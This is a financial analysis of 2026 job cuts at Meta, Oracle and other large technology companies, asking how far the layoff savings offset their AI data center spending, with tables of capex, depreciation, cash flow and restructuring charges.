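# Job cuts and AI capital spending at Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle in 2026

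## How a job cut can help pay for a data center

In 2026 several large American technology companies cut jobs while spending record sums on data centers, the buildings full of servers and chips that train and run artificial intelligence. By late July Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had cut nearly 50,000 jobs, around 6% of their corporate workforce, according to a Financial Times analysis summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on data centers on a similar scale. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers.

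Reporters and analysts soon linked the layoffs to the spending. In March, Reuters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff. Dawn's *Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (2026) repeated the two motives given by Reuters' sources: to offset the cost of AI infrastructure, and to prepare for AI helping each employee do more. Three days after the Reuters report, Roytburg's *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started* (2026) reported that Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, had told clients a 20% cut would save Meta $2 billion to $4 billion in 2026 and $5 billion to $8 billion in 2027. Shmulik thought Meta was more likely to put the money into AI infrastructure than return it to shareholders. A Meta spokesperson dismissed the Reuters story as "speculative reporting about theoretical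 approaches".

By late April, IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026) had described companies across software, cloud and telecom as slashing their workforces to move capital into AI. Meta had by then announced a cut of about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, said the cut would help "offset the other investments we're making" (quoted in Riemer, *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami*, 2026). The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also presented it as a trade-off.

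"Offset" and "fund" are imprecise words, though, so the same saving can pay for very little of a data center in one sense and all of it in another.

### The $650 billion figure

Early versions of the claim usually compared the layoffs with a single spending total. On February 6, the Bloomberg reporters Day and Bang (2026) calculated in *AI race* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion or so in 2026. Bloomberg's matching figure for 2025 was $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The 2026 total excludes Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing and made some of the year's largest job cuts.

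At least $130 billion of Bloomberg's total must belong to Microsoft, because the forecasts from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon add up to between $490 billion and $520 billion. On January 28, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Executives on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion on February 4, and Amazon forecast about $200 billion the next day.

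Microsoft had published no dollar forecast for the year, and its financial year ends in June. It reported capex of $37.5 billion for the last three months of 2025 and told analysts to expect somewhat less in the following quarter. Four quarters at the same rate would total $150 billion, but Day and Bang cite analysts who expected almost $105 billion for the year to June 2026. With that lower estimate, the four companies total at most $625 billion, close to the $630 billion that Angelo (2026) reported in *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* on the same day as Bloomberg's $650 billion. The choice of a Microsoft estimate probably explains most of the difference between the two reported totals.

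The same four companies' forecasts rose to a combined $725 billion after they reported first-quarter results in late April, according to the Financial Times. The right-hand column below uses the breakdown in The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026), with Meta's full range taken from Invezz's *Is Big Tech's $725B AI splurge being funded by mass layoffs?* (2026).

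| Company | Forecast for 2026, January–February | Forecast for 2026, after first-quarter results |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | up to $190 billion |
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $200 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion |
| Microsoft | none published; about $130 billion by subtraction | $190 billion |
| Total | about $650 billion | about $725 billion |

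If the subtraction is right, Microsoft accounts for about $60 billion of the $75 billion increase. Part of the increase covers higher prices rather than more computing. Microsoft's chief financial officer attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), and chip prices also raised Meta's forecast.

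The growth rate depends on which 2025 total is used. The Financial Times measured a 77% increase, from $410 billion in 2025. The Decoder's table shows a 101% increase because its 2025 figures add up to $360 billion. The $410 billion total seems more accurate, because the table lists $65 billion for Microsoft in 2025, which is less than Microsoft would spend in two quarters at the pace it had reached by December.

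By July 26 the Financial Times expected "well over $800 billion", but that figure included a fifth company, Oracle. In October *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported an estimate by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that spending on technology infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto's 2025 figure nearly matches the Financial Times's figure for four companies, so she most likely left out Oracle, and her lower estimate for 2026 doesn't show that the plans shrank. By then Meta had narrowed its own range to between $135 billion and $145 billion.

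None of these totals is purely AI spending. Amazon's includes warehouses and the rest of its delivery network (GeekWire, 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that most of the $200 billion would go to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and that some of that would serve non-AI computing.

### Wages and servers in the accounts

A salary that a company pays in March reduces its cash that month and its profit for that quarter.

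A company also pays for a server almost immediately, but because it still owns something valuable afterwards, accounting rules spread the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. This yearly charge, called depreciation, begins when the equipment goes into service. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capex in 2025, while its depreciation was $21.1 billion, up 38% from $15.3 billion in 2024. Much of that depreciation came from equipment bought in earlier years. Most of the cost of the 2025 purchases had yet to be deducted from Alphabet's profits, and its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, warned that depreciation would grow faster in 2026.

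How quickly a company charges its spending against profit depends on what it buys. Microsoft depreciates servers over six years. About two thirds of its capex in late 2025 went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and the rest on assets it expects to earn money from for 15 years or more. A billion dollars spent on processors therefore reduces next year's profit far more than a billion dollars spent on buildings.

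Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in during a period after paying wages and other running costs but before capex. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. In 2025, Meta's operating cash flow was $115.8 billion. From this it subtracted $69.7 billion of capital purchases and $2.5 billion of repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit, and reported free cash flow of $43.6 billion. Definitions vary slightly between companies. Amazon, for example, reduces its purchases figure by the money it received from asset sales and incentives before subtracting it from operating cash flow.

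Ignoring tax, cutting a dollar of wages adds a dollar to both free cash flow and profit. Cutting a dollar of server spending also adds a dollar to free cash flow, but if the servers would have lasted five years, it adds at most 20 cents to that year's profit. An executive who has promised a profit target can therefore spend five dollars on servers for each dollar cut from yearly payroll and still meet that target.

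Payroll was also the obvious large cost to consider cutting. Day and Bang note that Meta and Alphabet spent most of their money on salaries and stock grants for much of their existence. In 2025, for the first time in six years, Meta spent more on capex ($72.2 billion) than on research and development ($57.4 billion), which is mostly engineers' pay.

### Three meanings of "fund"

Companies do not keep the money saved by a layoff in a separate account, so nobody can trace it to a data center. The claim that job cuts fund data centers means that without the cuts, the company would have built less, borrowed more, reported a lower profit or faced angrier shareholders, and each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

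One interpretation is that a layoff supplies a meaningful part of the cash a company needs to pay its builders and chip suppliers. Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, had something like this in mind when he asked Alphabet in February how it would find efficiencies "to fund those growth investments". Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, replied that the more capital the company could free up internally, the more it could invest. Her examples were cheaper data center construction, coding agents and automated invoice handling, which can free up cash without a mass layoff.

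The view that a company cut jobs to pay for data centers is more plausible if the savings are large relative to capex, or to the gap between capex and operating cash flow, and if the company has trouble raising money elsewhere. It is less plausible if the company can borrow cheaply, as much of the industry was doing, or is still returning cash to shareholders. A company desperate for cash would normally stop buying back shares before it dismissed engineers. Microsoft spent $12.7 billion on dividends and share repurchases in the same quarter that it spent $37.5 billion on capex.

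**Holding the profit margin.** A company may have plenty of cash and still cut other costs, because rising depreciation from past purchases reduces the share of revenue that remains as profit. In February, Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told analysts that AI investment and its depreciation put downward pressure on the AWS margin, and that Amazon worked "to offset that with efficiencies and cost reductions", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. He did not mention layoffs in that answer.

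The fair comparison here is between the yearly payroll saving and the yearly increase in depreciation. A public profit target strengthens the argument that job cuts help pay for data centers, because it gives managers a stated goal to meet. Meta had such a target. It expected operating income in 2026 to exceed the 2025 level, even though it forecast that total expenses would rise from $117.7 billion to between $162 billion and $169 billion. Depreciation alone understates the pressure on profit, since Meta's expense forecast also included rented cloud capacity and the cost of running its data centers.

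A layoff too small to matter much in either set of accounts may still reassure investors that managers who are spending heavily on chips are watching costs elsewhere. Investors had reason to want that reassurance. Day and Bang report that Microsoft's January results, with capex above estimates, set off the second-largest one-day loss of market value for any stock, and Amazon's shares fell after its $200 billion capex forecast.

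Useful evidence that a layoff is meant as a signal to investors includes its timing (for example, if it comes with a higher capex forecast), what investors demanded beforehand, and how executives present the cuts to them. A rise in the share price is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller wage bill raises profits whether or not anyone sees the cuts as a signal. Shmulik estimated that a 20% job cut at Meta would add 3% to 5% to its 2026 earnings per share.

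One layoff can do all of these things. Gale's remark about offsetting other investments would fit any of them, so readers need the arithmetic as well as a quotation like this to tell which ones apply.

### A worked example

Suppose a company buys servers for $10 billion and expects them to last five years, so depreciation is $2 billion a year. At the start of the same year, it cuts 5,000 jobs that each cost $400,000 a year in pay and benefits, which saves $2 billion a year. Severance, the one-time payments to the people who leave, costs $150,000 per person, or $0.75 billion in total, all in the first year.

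The first-year saving is therefore $1.25 billion, which covers only an eighth of the price of the servers. The company must get the other $8.75 billion from its existing business, its reserves or a lender.

The effect on profit is quite different. In the first year the saving after severance covers $1.25 billion of the $2 billion depreciation charge. Companies often report severance separately as part of a restructuring charge, and investors who ignore it would see the wage saving offset all the depreciation even in that first year. From the second year, wages are $2 billion lower and depreciation is $2 billion higher, so profit is the same as before the company bought the servers. Over five years the company saves $9.25 billion after severance, nearly the whole price of the servers, but the money arrives too late to pay the supplier. The company could borrow and repay most of the loan from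 the later savings, though interest would add to its costs.

This example assumes that the company buys servers only once, but the technology companies were buying more of them every year. If the company in the example spends another $10 billion each year, each purchase adds more depreciation, while the annual saving from the single layoff stays the same.

| Year | Cash spent on servers | Depreciation | Payroll saving after severance | Share of cash covered | Share of depreciation covered |
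|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.25 billion | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | $10 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% | 20% |

By the fifth year, annual depreciation equals annual capex, and the savings from the layoff cover only a fifth of either. To keep profit steady through layoffs alone, the company would have to cut another 5,000 jobs every year, 25,000 in all. In practice, it would hope for revenue from the servers. A layoff can hold the margin for a year or two in the meantime, but without that revenue, no plausible number of layoffs would offset the depreciation for long.

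The real saving is smaller than the number of jobs cut multiplied by pay per job. A layoff halfway through the year saves only half as much that year, or $1 billion in the example, and severance reduces that to $0.25 billion. After tax at the 13% to 16% rate that Meta expected for 2026, a $2 billion saving is worth about $1.7 billion in cash. New hiring can use up the rest. In January, Meta expected employee pay to be the second-largest source of its cost growth, mainly because it was recruiting technical staff. Alphabet also planned to keep hiring in AI and cloud computing.

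Stock pay is another reason profit and cash differ. Technology companies pay many employees partly in their own shares. The value of those shares counts as an expense and lowers profit, but the company hands over no money, so accountants add the expense back when they calculate operating cash flow. If $150,000 of each $400,000 in the example is paid in shares, the layoff still raises yearly profit by $2 billion but saves only $1.25 billion a year in cash. After severance, the first-year cash saving falls to $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the price of the servers.

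Meta's share-based pay came to $20.4 billion in 2025, or about $259,000 for each of the 78,865 people it employed at the end of the year. Paying in shares still requires some cash. When employees receive their stock, Meta holds some of it back and pays the tax on their behalf in cash, which took $18.4 billion in 2025. Having fewer employees would eventually reduce these tax payments, but Meta records them under financing, so the saving would not appear in its free cash flow.

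Shmulik's figures for Meta can be used to check the invented saving of $400,000 per job. A fifth of Meta's roughly 79,000 employees is 15,800 people, so his estimate for 2027 implies a saving of about $320,000 to $510,000 per job, a range that includes the invented figure. His estimated saving for 2026, $2 billion to $4 billion, equals 1.5% to 3.5% of the capex that Meta forecast in January. It would have covered most or all of the $3.1 billion increase in Meta's depreciation and amortization in 2025. Both estimates assume a layoff twice as large as the one Meta announced in April.

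## Meta: the trade-off stated by the chief executive

Meta was unusually open about linking its layoffs to its AI spending. Its chief people officer described the layoffs as a way to offset investments, and its chief financial officer repeated the point to analysts. A day later, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that more money for computing meant less for people. Meta also publishes enough about its cash, costs and staff numbers for outsiders to check how much the layoffs could have contributed to the AI spending.

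### From the March report to the May layoffs

Meta was already shrinking slightly when Reuters reported in mid-March that the company was planning to lay off a fifth or more of its staff. It had 78,865 employees at the end of December and 77,986 at the end of March. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* that in April Meta also announced about 700 layoffs in Reality Labs, which makes its virtual reality headsets and smart glasses.

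The company-wide plan became public on April 23, when Bloomberg published Janelle Gale's memo. Meta would lay off about 8,000 people on May 20 and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. Reuters had described a layoff twice as large, but the unfilled roles made up much of the difference. Gale cited greater efficiency and the need to offset other investments, and called the decision "not an easy tradeoff".

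Six days later Meta (2026) raised its capex guidance, the public forecast of its capital spending for the year, from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, described the company's data center and cloud computing plans and then turned to the layoffs. She said that a leaner company would move faster and that the cuts would help "offset the substantial investments we're making". After that, there was little doubt that Gale had meant the investments in data centers and cloud computing.

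In the same announcement, Meta left its forecast for total expenses unchanged at $162 billion to $169 billion. This is weak evidence that the layoffs made room for the extra capex. Depreciated over five years, an extra $10 billion of equipment would add $2 billion a year to expenses, and much less in what remained of 2026. The forecast's $7 billion range could have absorbed that without any layoffs.

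Zuckerberg spoke to employees about the cuts at a town hall on April 30. Reuters obtained details of the session, which The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) quotes. He named "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things" as Meta's "two major cost centers". He said investing more in one left less capital for the other, so "we do need to take down the size of the company somewhat".

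This is a stronger statement than Gale's, because Zuckerberg described a limited pool of capital from which Meta paid for both computers and staff.

The layoffs began on May 20 as planned. Li had told analysts in April that Meta did not know what its best long-term size would be, and at the town hall Gale did not rule out more cuts. The Next Web reported at the time that Meta planned additional layoffs for the second half of the year. Zuckerberg later said he expected no further company-wide cuts in 2026, which did not exclude smaller cuts within a division.

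### AI tools as a reason for the cuts

Zuckerberg also denied that AI had made the 8,000 people unnecessary. He told the town hall that getting employees to use AI tools and work more efficiently was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", and added, "We'll see how all this stuff trends."

On Meta's call with analysts a day earlier, he had instead emphasized how much small teams could do. He said he was seeing more and more cases of one or two people building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. He wanted to build the company around such people and streamline teams "so they aren't bigger than they need to be". According to The Next Web, he had also claimed that output per engineer had risen 30% since early 2025 because of AI coding tools.

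The two accounts are compatible. If a team of two can do the work of twenty, a company can dismiss eighteen people or start nine more projects. Zuckerberg told analysts that he mainly wanted to build more things, and a limit on spending could explain why Meta did not keep everyone to build them. But AI tools would have made it easier to decide that Meta could manage with 8,000 fewer people. Zuckerberg also had a practical reason for the denial, since employees who expect to lose their jobs to AI tools have little incentive to adopt them.

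The tools also cost money. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li listed payments for other companies' AI tokens, the units of text AI developers charge for, among the four main causes of rising expenses. In April she had described employees managing AI agents that run experiments and build products. Some of Meta's spending on computing therefore supports its own engineers, so Zuckerberg's two cost centers are less separate than he made them sound.

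### What the layoffs save

Any estimate of the annual payroll saving depends on the assumed cost per job. This report again uses $400,000, including salary, benefits and stock, which is near the middle of the range implied by Shmulik's March estimates.

The true average for all Meta employees may be higher. Share-based pay alone ran at a yearly rate of about $350,000 per employee in the first half of 2026. But very large stock awards to a few AI researchers probably raise that average, and Meta is unlikely to have laid off many of those researchers.

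| | 8,000 layoffs | Layoffs plus 6,000 cancelled roles |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payroll saving at $400,000 per job | $3.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Saving at $320,000–510,000 per job | $2.6–4.1 billion | $4.5–7.1 billion |
| Central saving as a share of $140 billion capex | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Central saving per quarter | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Share of the rise in quarterly depreciation and amortization | 40% | 70% |

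The right-hand column is less certain. Cancelling an open role prevents costs from rising but does not reduce Meta's current spending, and some of those roles might have stayed empty anyway.

The $140 billion is the midpoint of Meta's October guidance of $135 billion to $145 billion. At that rate, Meta spends as much on capex in a little over eight days as the 8,000 layoffs save in a year. The largest saving in the table, $7.1 billion, would cover only about 5% of capex even at the low end of the guidance.

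Higher component prices alone cost Meta more than the layoffs save. Zuckerberg attributed most of April's $10 billion increase in capex guidance to more expensive components, especially memory. That means more than $5 billion, compared with a central estimate of $3.2 billion a year in savings from the layoffs.

The saving in 2026 is much smaller because the layoffs came almost five months into the year and Meta had to pay severance. It recorded $1.18 billion in severance in the second quarter, or roughly $150,000 per person. Even if all the salaries had stopped on May 20, the company would have saved just under $2 billion by the end of the year. Subtracting severance leaves about $0.8 billion, or 0.6% of 2026 capex.

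The layoffs may well have cost Meta more cash in 2026 than they saved, because part of the saving is in stock. If the people who left had received the 2025 average of $259,000 a year in stock, each departure would save about $141,000 a year in cash, or $1.1 billion for all 8,000. Severance cost about the same amount, so Meta would need roughly a year to break even, or somewhat less after counting lower tax payments on employees' stock.

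The layoffs matter much more for profit. Depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as acquired technology) rose from $4.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $6.4 billion a year later. The layoffs save about $0.8 billion a quarter in wages and stock, or about 40% of that increase.

That share is likely to shrink as Meta keeps buying equipment. The book value of its property and equipment rose from $176 billion to $226 billion in the first six months of 2026, and much of the increase has probably not yet been recorded as depreciation.

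Zuckerberg's account describes Meta's expenses fairly well but is rather inaccurate about how the company paid for its servers.

### Meta's other sources of cash

Meta generated $64.1 billion of operating cash flow in the first half of 2026, up from $49.6 billion a year earlier. It spent $50.9 billion on capex, including repayments on finance leases, which left $13.2 billion of free cash flow. Only $784 million of that came in the second quarter.

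| Source of cash, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $64.1 billion |
| New long-term debt | $24.9 billion |
| Stopping share buybacks | $22.9 billion less spent than a year earlier |
| Lower tax payments (already counted in operating cash flow) | $3.5 billion less paid than a year earlier |
| For comparison: six months of the payroll saving at its full rate, including stock | $1.6 billion |

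Meta bought back no shares in the first half of 2026. It had spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025, and had already slowed them to $3.2 billion in the third quarter of that year (Meta, 2025). The halt partly supports Zuckerberg's account, because Meta gave up buybacks before it dismissed employees. Halting buybacks freed about seven times as much cash in six months as the layoffs save in a year.

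Meta was not running out of money, though. It still paid $2.7 billion in dividends in the half-year, and its cash and marketable securities grew from $81.6 billion to $90.3 billion, although they would have fallen without the second quarter's borrowing. Meta seems to have been raising money ahead of bills it expected later. Borrowing about an eighth more in the second quarter would have let it build the same data centers and pay the 8,000 employees for another year.

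Lower tax payments also freed up more cash than the layoffs did. Meta paid $2.0 billion in taxes in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and the whole decline came in the second quarter. The main cause was probably the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, an American tax law enacted in July 2025, after Meta had made its payments for the first half of that year. The law lets companies deduct domestic research costs and many equipment purchases immediately instead of over several years. If the equipment rules explain much of the decline, Meta's tax savings offset some of its capital spending.

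This is separate from the $8.03 billion tax benefit that Meta recorded in the first quarter. That benefit followed a US Treasury notice about how a minimum tax on large companies treats research costs from earlier years, and it reversed about half of a $15.93 billion charge from 2025. It raised reported net income, but Meta's tax payments that quarter were slightly higher than a year before.

Meta has also made commitments that don't appear as capex right away. New cloud contracts and purchase agreements added $107 billion to its contractual obligations in the first quarter. The layoffs would take more than 33 years to save that much at $3.2 billion a year.

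On July 28, Meta announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. Verdict (2026) described it as a joint venture that would also own the site. Such a venture can use outside money for construction while Meta pays for the capacity over time.

Meta had already set up a similar venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for Hyperion, its large data center in Louisiana. In some of these projects, Meta backstops, or guarantees, part of the partners' investment. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked how investors should think about Meta's off-balance-sheet commitments, which are future payments it has agreed to but does not yet count as debt. Li replied that the ventures let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years and that the value of the backstop falls over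 time.

Squali also asked whether Meta might raise money by selling shares. Li said there were no plans to announce and called operating cash flow "the primary pillar" of Meta's financing.

In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting stock, Class C, which it plans to list in January 2027. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), Meta intends to use the shares for future investment, acquisitions and employee pay while preserving its voting structure.

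Existing shareholders will receive one Class C share for every share they own, so Meta would raise cash only by selling more Class C shares later. It could also save cash by paying employees in Class C shares instead of raising their salaries.

Financing AI may not be the only purpose. In a securities filing, Meta warned that Zuckerberg's voting power could fall to around 53% or lower if he had to sell many of his shares to pay a proposed California wealth tax on billionaires. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) points out that he could sell Class C shares instead and keep his votes.

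### Pay rose as Meta cut jobs

Spending on employees rose along with spending on data centers, whereas it should have fallen if people and computing had simply competed for a fixed budget.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $89.8 billion | $117.1 billion | +30% |
| Total costs and expenses | $51.8 billion | $75.5 billion | +46% |
| Research and development | $25.1 billion | $39.4 billion | +57% |
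| Share-based pay | $9.0 billion | $13.7 billion | +52% |
| Depreciation and amortization | $8.2 billion | $12.4 billion | +50% |
| Headcount on June 30 | about 76,000 | 75,472 | −1% |

The June headcount still includes the roughly 8,000 people who were leaving, so the first-half figures include the severance but little of the saving from the layoffs. But the size of the increases shows that the eventual saving will be small compared with the growth in other spending on staff.

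In the second quarter, total costs were $15.0 billion higher than a year earlier. Share-based pay accounted for $2.8 billion of the increase, depreciation and amortization for $2.0 billion, newly recorded legal charges for $2.4 billion and severance for $1.2 billion. That leaves about $6.5 billion for everything else, including cash salaries, cloud rental, AI tokens and the cost of running data centers. The breakdown is approximate, since severance can include some stock.

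On the Meta call, Li said that employee pay, excluding severance, had grown because of technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent". She had given the same explanation in April, but did not put a dollar figure on it either time.

Share-based pay gives the best indication of the scale. The number of employees barely changed over the year, so the 58% increase in the second quarter came almost entirely from more stock per person. Given Li's explanation, new AI researchers probably account for much of the increase, although larger awards to existing staff could also have contributed. The extra $2.8 billion that quarter is about three and a half times what the layoffs save per quarter.

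Research and development expense is a much worse measure of AI salaries because it also includes the computing Meta's researchers use. It rose by $14.3 billion in the first half, while share-based pay across the company rose by only $4.7 billion. Attributing the full increase to expensive new hires would greatly exaggerate their pay.

These figures suggest that Meta was moving money between groups of employees as well as from employees to data centers. The money saved by laying off a recruiter could just as well have gone toward an AI researcher's stock award as toward a server. Zuckerberg's division of costs into two centers doesn't show transfers between employees, because the recruiter and the researcher both belong to the "people-oriented" one.

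Reality Labs was another possible source of savings. The division lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than five times the payroll saving from the layoffs over six months. Gerut reported that Meta said in October that it would shift investment from Reality Labs to AI.

### Legal settlements and the third quarter

Free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, falling to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating income, the profit before interest and taxes, fell 37% to $13.0 billion, but for different reasons.

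Most of the fall in profit came from a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement Meta reached in August with US state attorneys general over harm to teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have been about $22.9 billion, 11% higher than a year earlier, and the operating margin would have been 35% rather than 20%. The margin would still have fallen from 40%, because other costs grew faster than revenue. Meta (2026) reported total costs of $51.6 billion, up 68%. Without the charge, costs rose 36%, while revenue rose 26%.

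The settlement explains little of the change in free cash flow. Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over roughly a decade, with the exact amount depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate, so it cannot have paid most of the money by September. Capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion, while operating cash flow grew by just under $3 billion, to about $32.8 billion, and no longer covered it.

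Meta decided on the layoffs in April, four months before the settlement, so the settlement cannot explain that decision either. The company had been warning investors that trials over young users could lead to large losses, but Gale, Li and Zuckerberg all attributed the cuts to investment.

Meta expected most of the 8,000 laid-off employees to leave its headcount by the end of September. Subtracting all 8,000 from the June figure leaves about 67,500 people before any new hiring, compared with 78,450 in September 2025. That is about 11,400 fewer than at the start of 2026, because other departures had outnumbered hires by about 3,400 before the layoffs were counted. If Meta replaced none of these 11,400 people, it would save about $4.6 billion a year in payroll at $400,000 per job, instead of $3.2 billion from the 8,000 layoffs alone.

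The fourth quarter would put far more strain on Meta's cash. Meta had spent $85.8 billion on capex by the end of September, so it would have to spend another $49 billion in three months to reach the low end of its guidance, or $59 billion to reach the high end. If operating cash flow stayed at the third-quarter level, free cash flow for the quarter would be between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion. Revenue is usually higher at the end of the year, which should reduce the shortfall, but the layoffs would reduce it by well under $1 billion.

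It is less clear whether Meta will meet its profit target. In July it still expected its 2026 operating income to exceed that of 2025, which was about $83.3 billion on revenue of $201 billion. By the end of September it had earned $54.6 billion, so it needed another $28.7 billion. With fourth-quarter revenue forecast at $73 billion to $76 billion, Meta could reach the target if it kept costs below about $44 billion to $47 billion. Third-quarter costs, excluding the settlement, were $41.7 billion and rising.

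The margin is so small that a saving of $0.8 billion could determine whether Meta reaches the target. On October 21, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the company misled users about the privacy of their data. Meta plans to appeal, but if it had to record the full penalty in 2026, it would miss the target by many times what the layoffs save in a year.

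## Oracle: cuts at a company that spends more cash than it earns

When Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, Oracle's capex had already exceeded its operating cash flow for over a year. In fiscal 2026, which ran from June 2025 to May 2026, Oracle generated $32.0 billion in operating cash flow and spent $55.7 billion on capex, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion the year before.

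Oracle is also much smaller than the other companies. Its fiscal 2026 revenue was $67.4 billion, a third of Meta's 2025 revenue. It spent 83 cents on capex for every dollar of revenue, compared with Meta's 36 cents. It was already heavily indebted. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle's debt rose from $92.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2025 to $108.1 billion six months later, and by May 2026 it had reached $129.5 billion.

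Most of the new data centers are for a few very large customers, above all OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In September 2025 Oracle disclosed that its contracted future revenue had risen to $455 billion after a $300 billion agreement with OpenAI, according to Entrepreneur. By May 2026 the total was $638 billion, but Oracle expected to earn only about 12% of it in the following year. No single customer had yet accounted for 10% of Oracle's annual revenue. Oracle therefore has to build now for customers who will mostly pay later. It warned investors that if a key customer could not pay, it might be left with long leases on data centers it did not need.

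Oracle spends more cash than it earns, so it is the most likely of the four companies to have cut jobs because it needed the cash.

### The restructuring plan and the layoffs

Oracle's layoffs began well before the ones that made headlines in March 2026. Oracle named a Fiscal 2026 restructuring plan in its September 2025 quarterly filing, and it recorded $415 million of restructuring and other costs in the quarter that ended that August. The OpenAI contract also became public that September, so the timing fits either a plan to free up money for data centers or an ordinary reorganization.

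The expected cost of the plan then rose twice.

| Date | Expected cost of the plan | Charges booked so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | up to $1.6 billion | $0.83 billion |
| End of February 2026 | up to $2.1 billion | $0.98 billion |
| End of May 2026 | up to $2.1 billion | $1.80 billion |
| September 2026 | about $2.8 billion | about $1.9 billion |

CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) reported the first budget increase in March and predicted larger layoffs. The cuts came early on March 31, when staff in several countries, including India, Mexico and the United States, learned without warning from an "Oracle Leadership" email that they had lost their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026). TechSpot (2026) quoted the email as attributing the decision to "Oracle's current business needs",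 and affected workers said that day was their last. Oracle would not say how many people it had laid off.

Judging by Oracle's restructuring charges, the March layoffs may have affected about 10,000 people, fewer than the 20,000 to 30,000 in circulated estimates. Oracle booked about $0.82 billion in the quarter that included March 31, a little under half of the year's charges. The 10,000 figure assumes that severance per person was similar throughout the year. It is only a rough guide, because severance differs widely between countries and companies sometimes book the cost before they notify anyone.

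Oracle's headcount fell 13%, from about 162,000 in May 2025 to about 141,000 in May 2026. The drop of 21,000 counts resignations and subtracts new hires, so the number of layoffs could be higher or lower.

Dividing the year's charges under the plan by 21,000 gives about $86,000 per person, compared with roughly $150,000 at Meta. Oracle's figure is probably lower partly because 92,000 of its remaining 141,000 employees work outside the United States. Oracle hires in lower-cost countries to control expenses.

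In September 2026 Oracle laid off more people and raised the plan to about $2.8 billion, leaving about $0.9 billion still to book. At $86,000 per person, that would pay for roughly 10,000 more departures, including the September layoffs.

### The reasons in the annual report

Oracle published its annual report on June 22, and press accounts soon differed on how much the company blamed AI for the cuts. GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026) described the restructuring as "partly driven" by AI. CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* (2026) called AI "a big part" of the reason.

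Both accounts drew on a risk factor, one of the warnings to investors that every American annual report contains. In it, Oracle listed reasons for adjusting its workforce: new managers, products or strategies; acquisitions; performance issues; and "other internal and external considerations". Some of these things happened that year. For example, Oracle replaced its chief executive with two new ones in September 2025.

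At the end of the same paragraph, Oracle listed "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations" as an additional cause. It wrote that these "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Some cuts linked to AI had therefore already happened, but Oracle didn't say how many.

According to the restructuring note in Oracle's financial statements, the purpose of this plan was to carry out strategic measures and improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". Oracle's description of its previous plan, from fiscal 2024, mentions acquisitions and operational activities but not AI.

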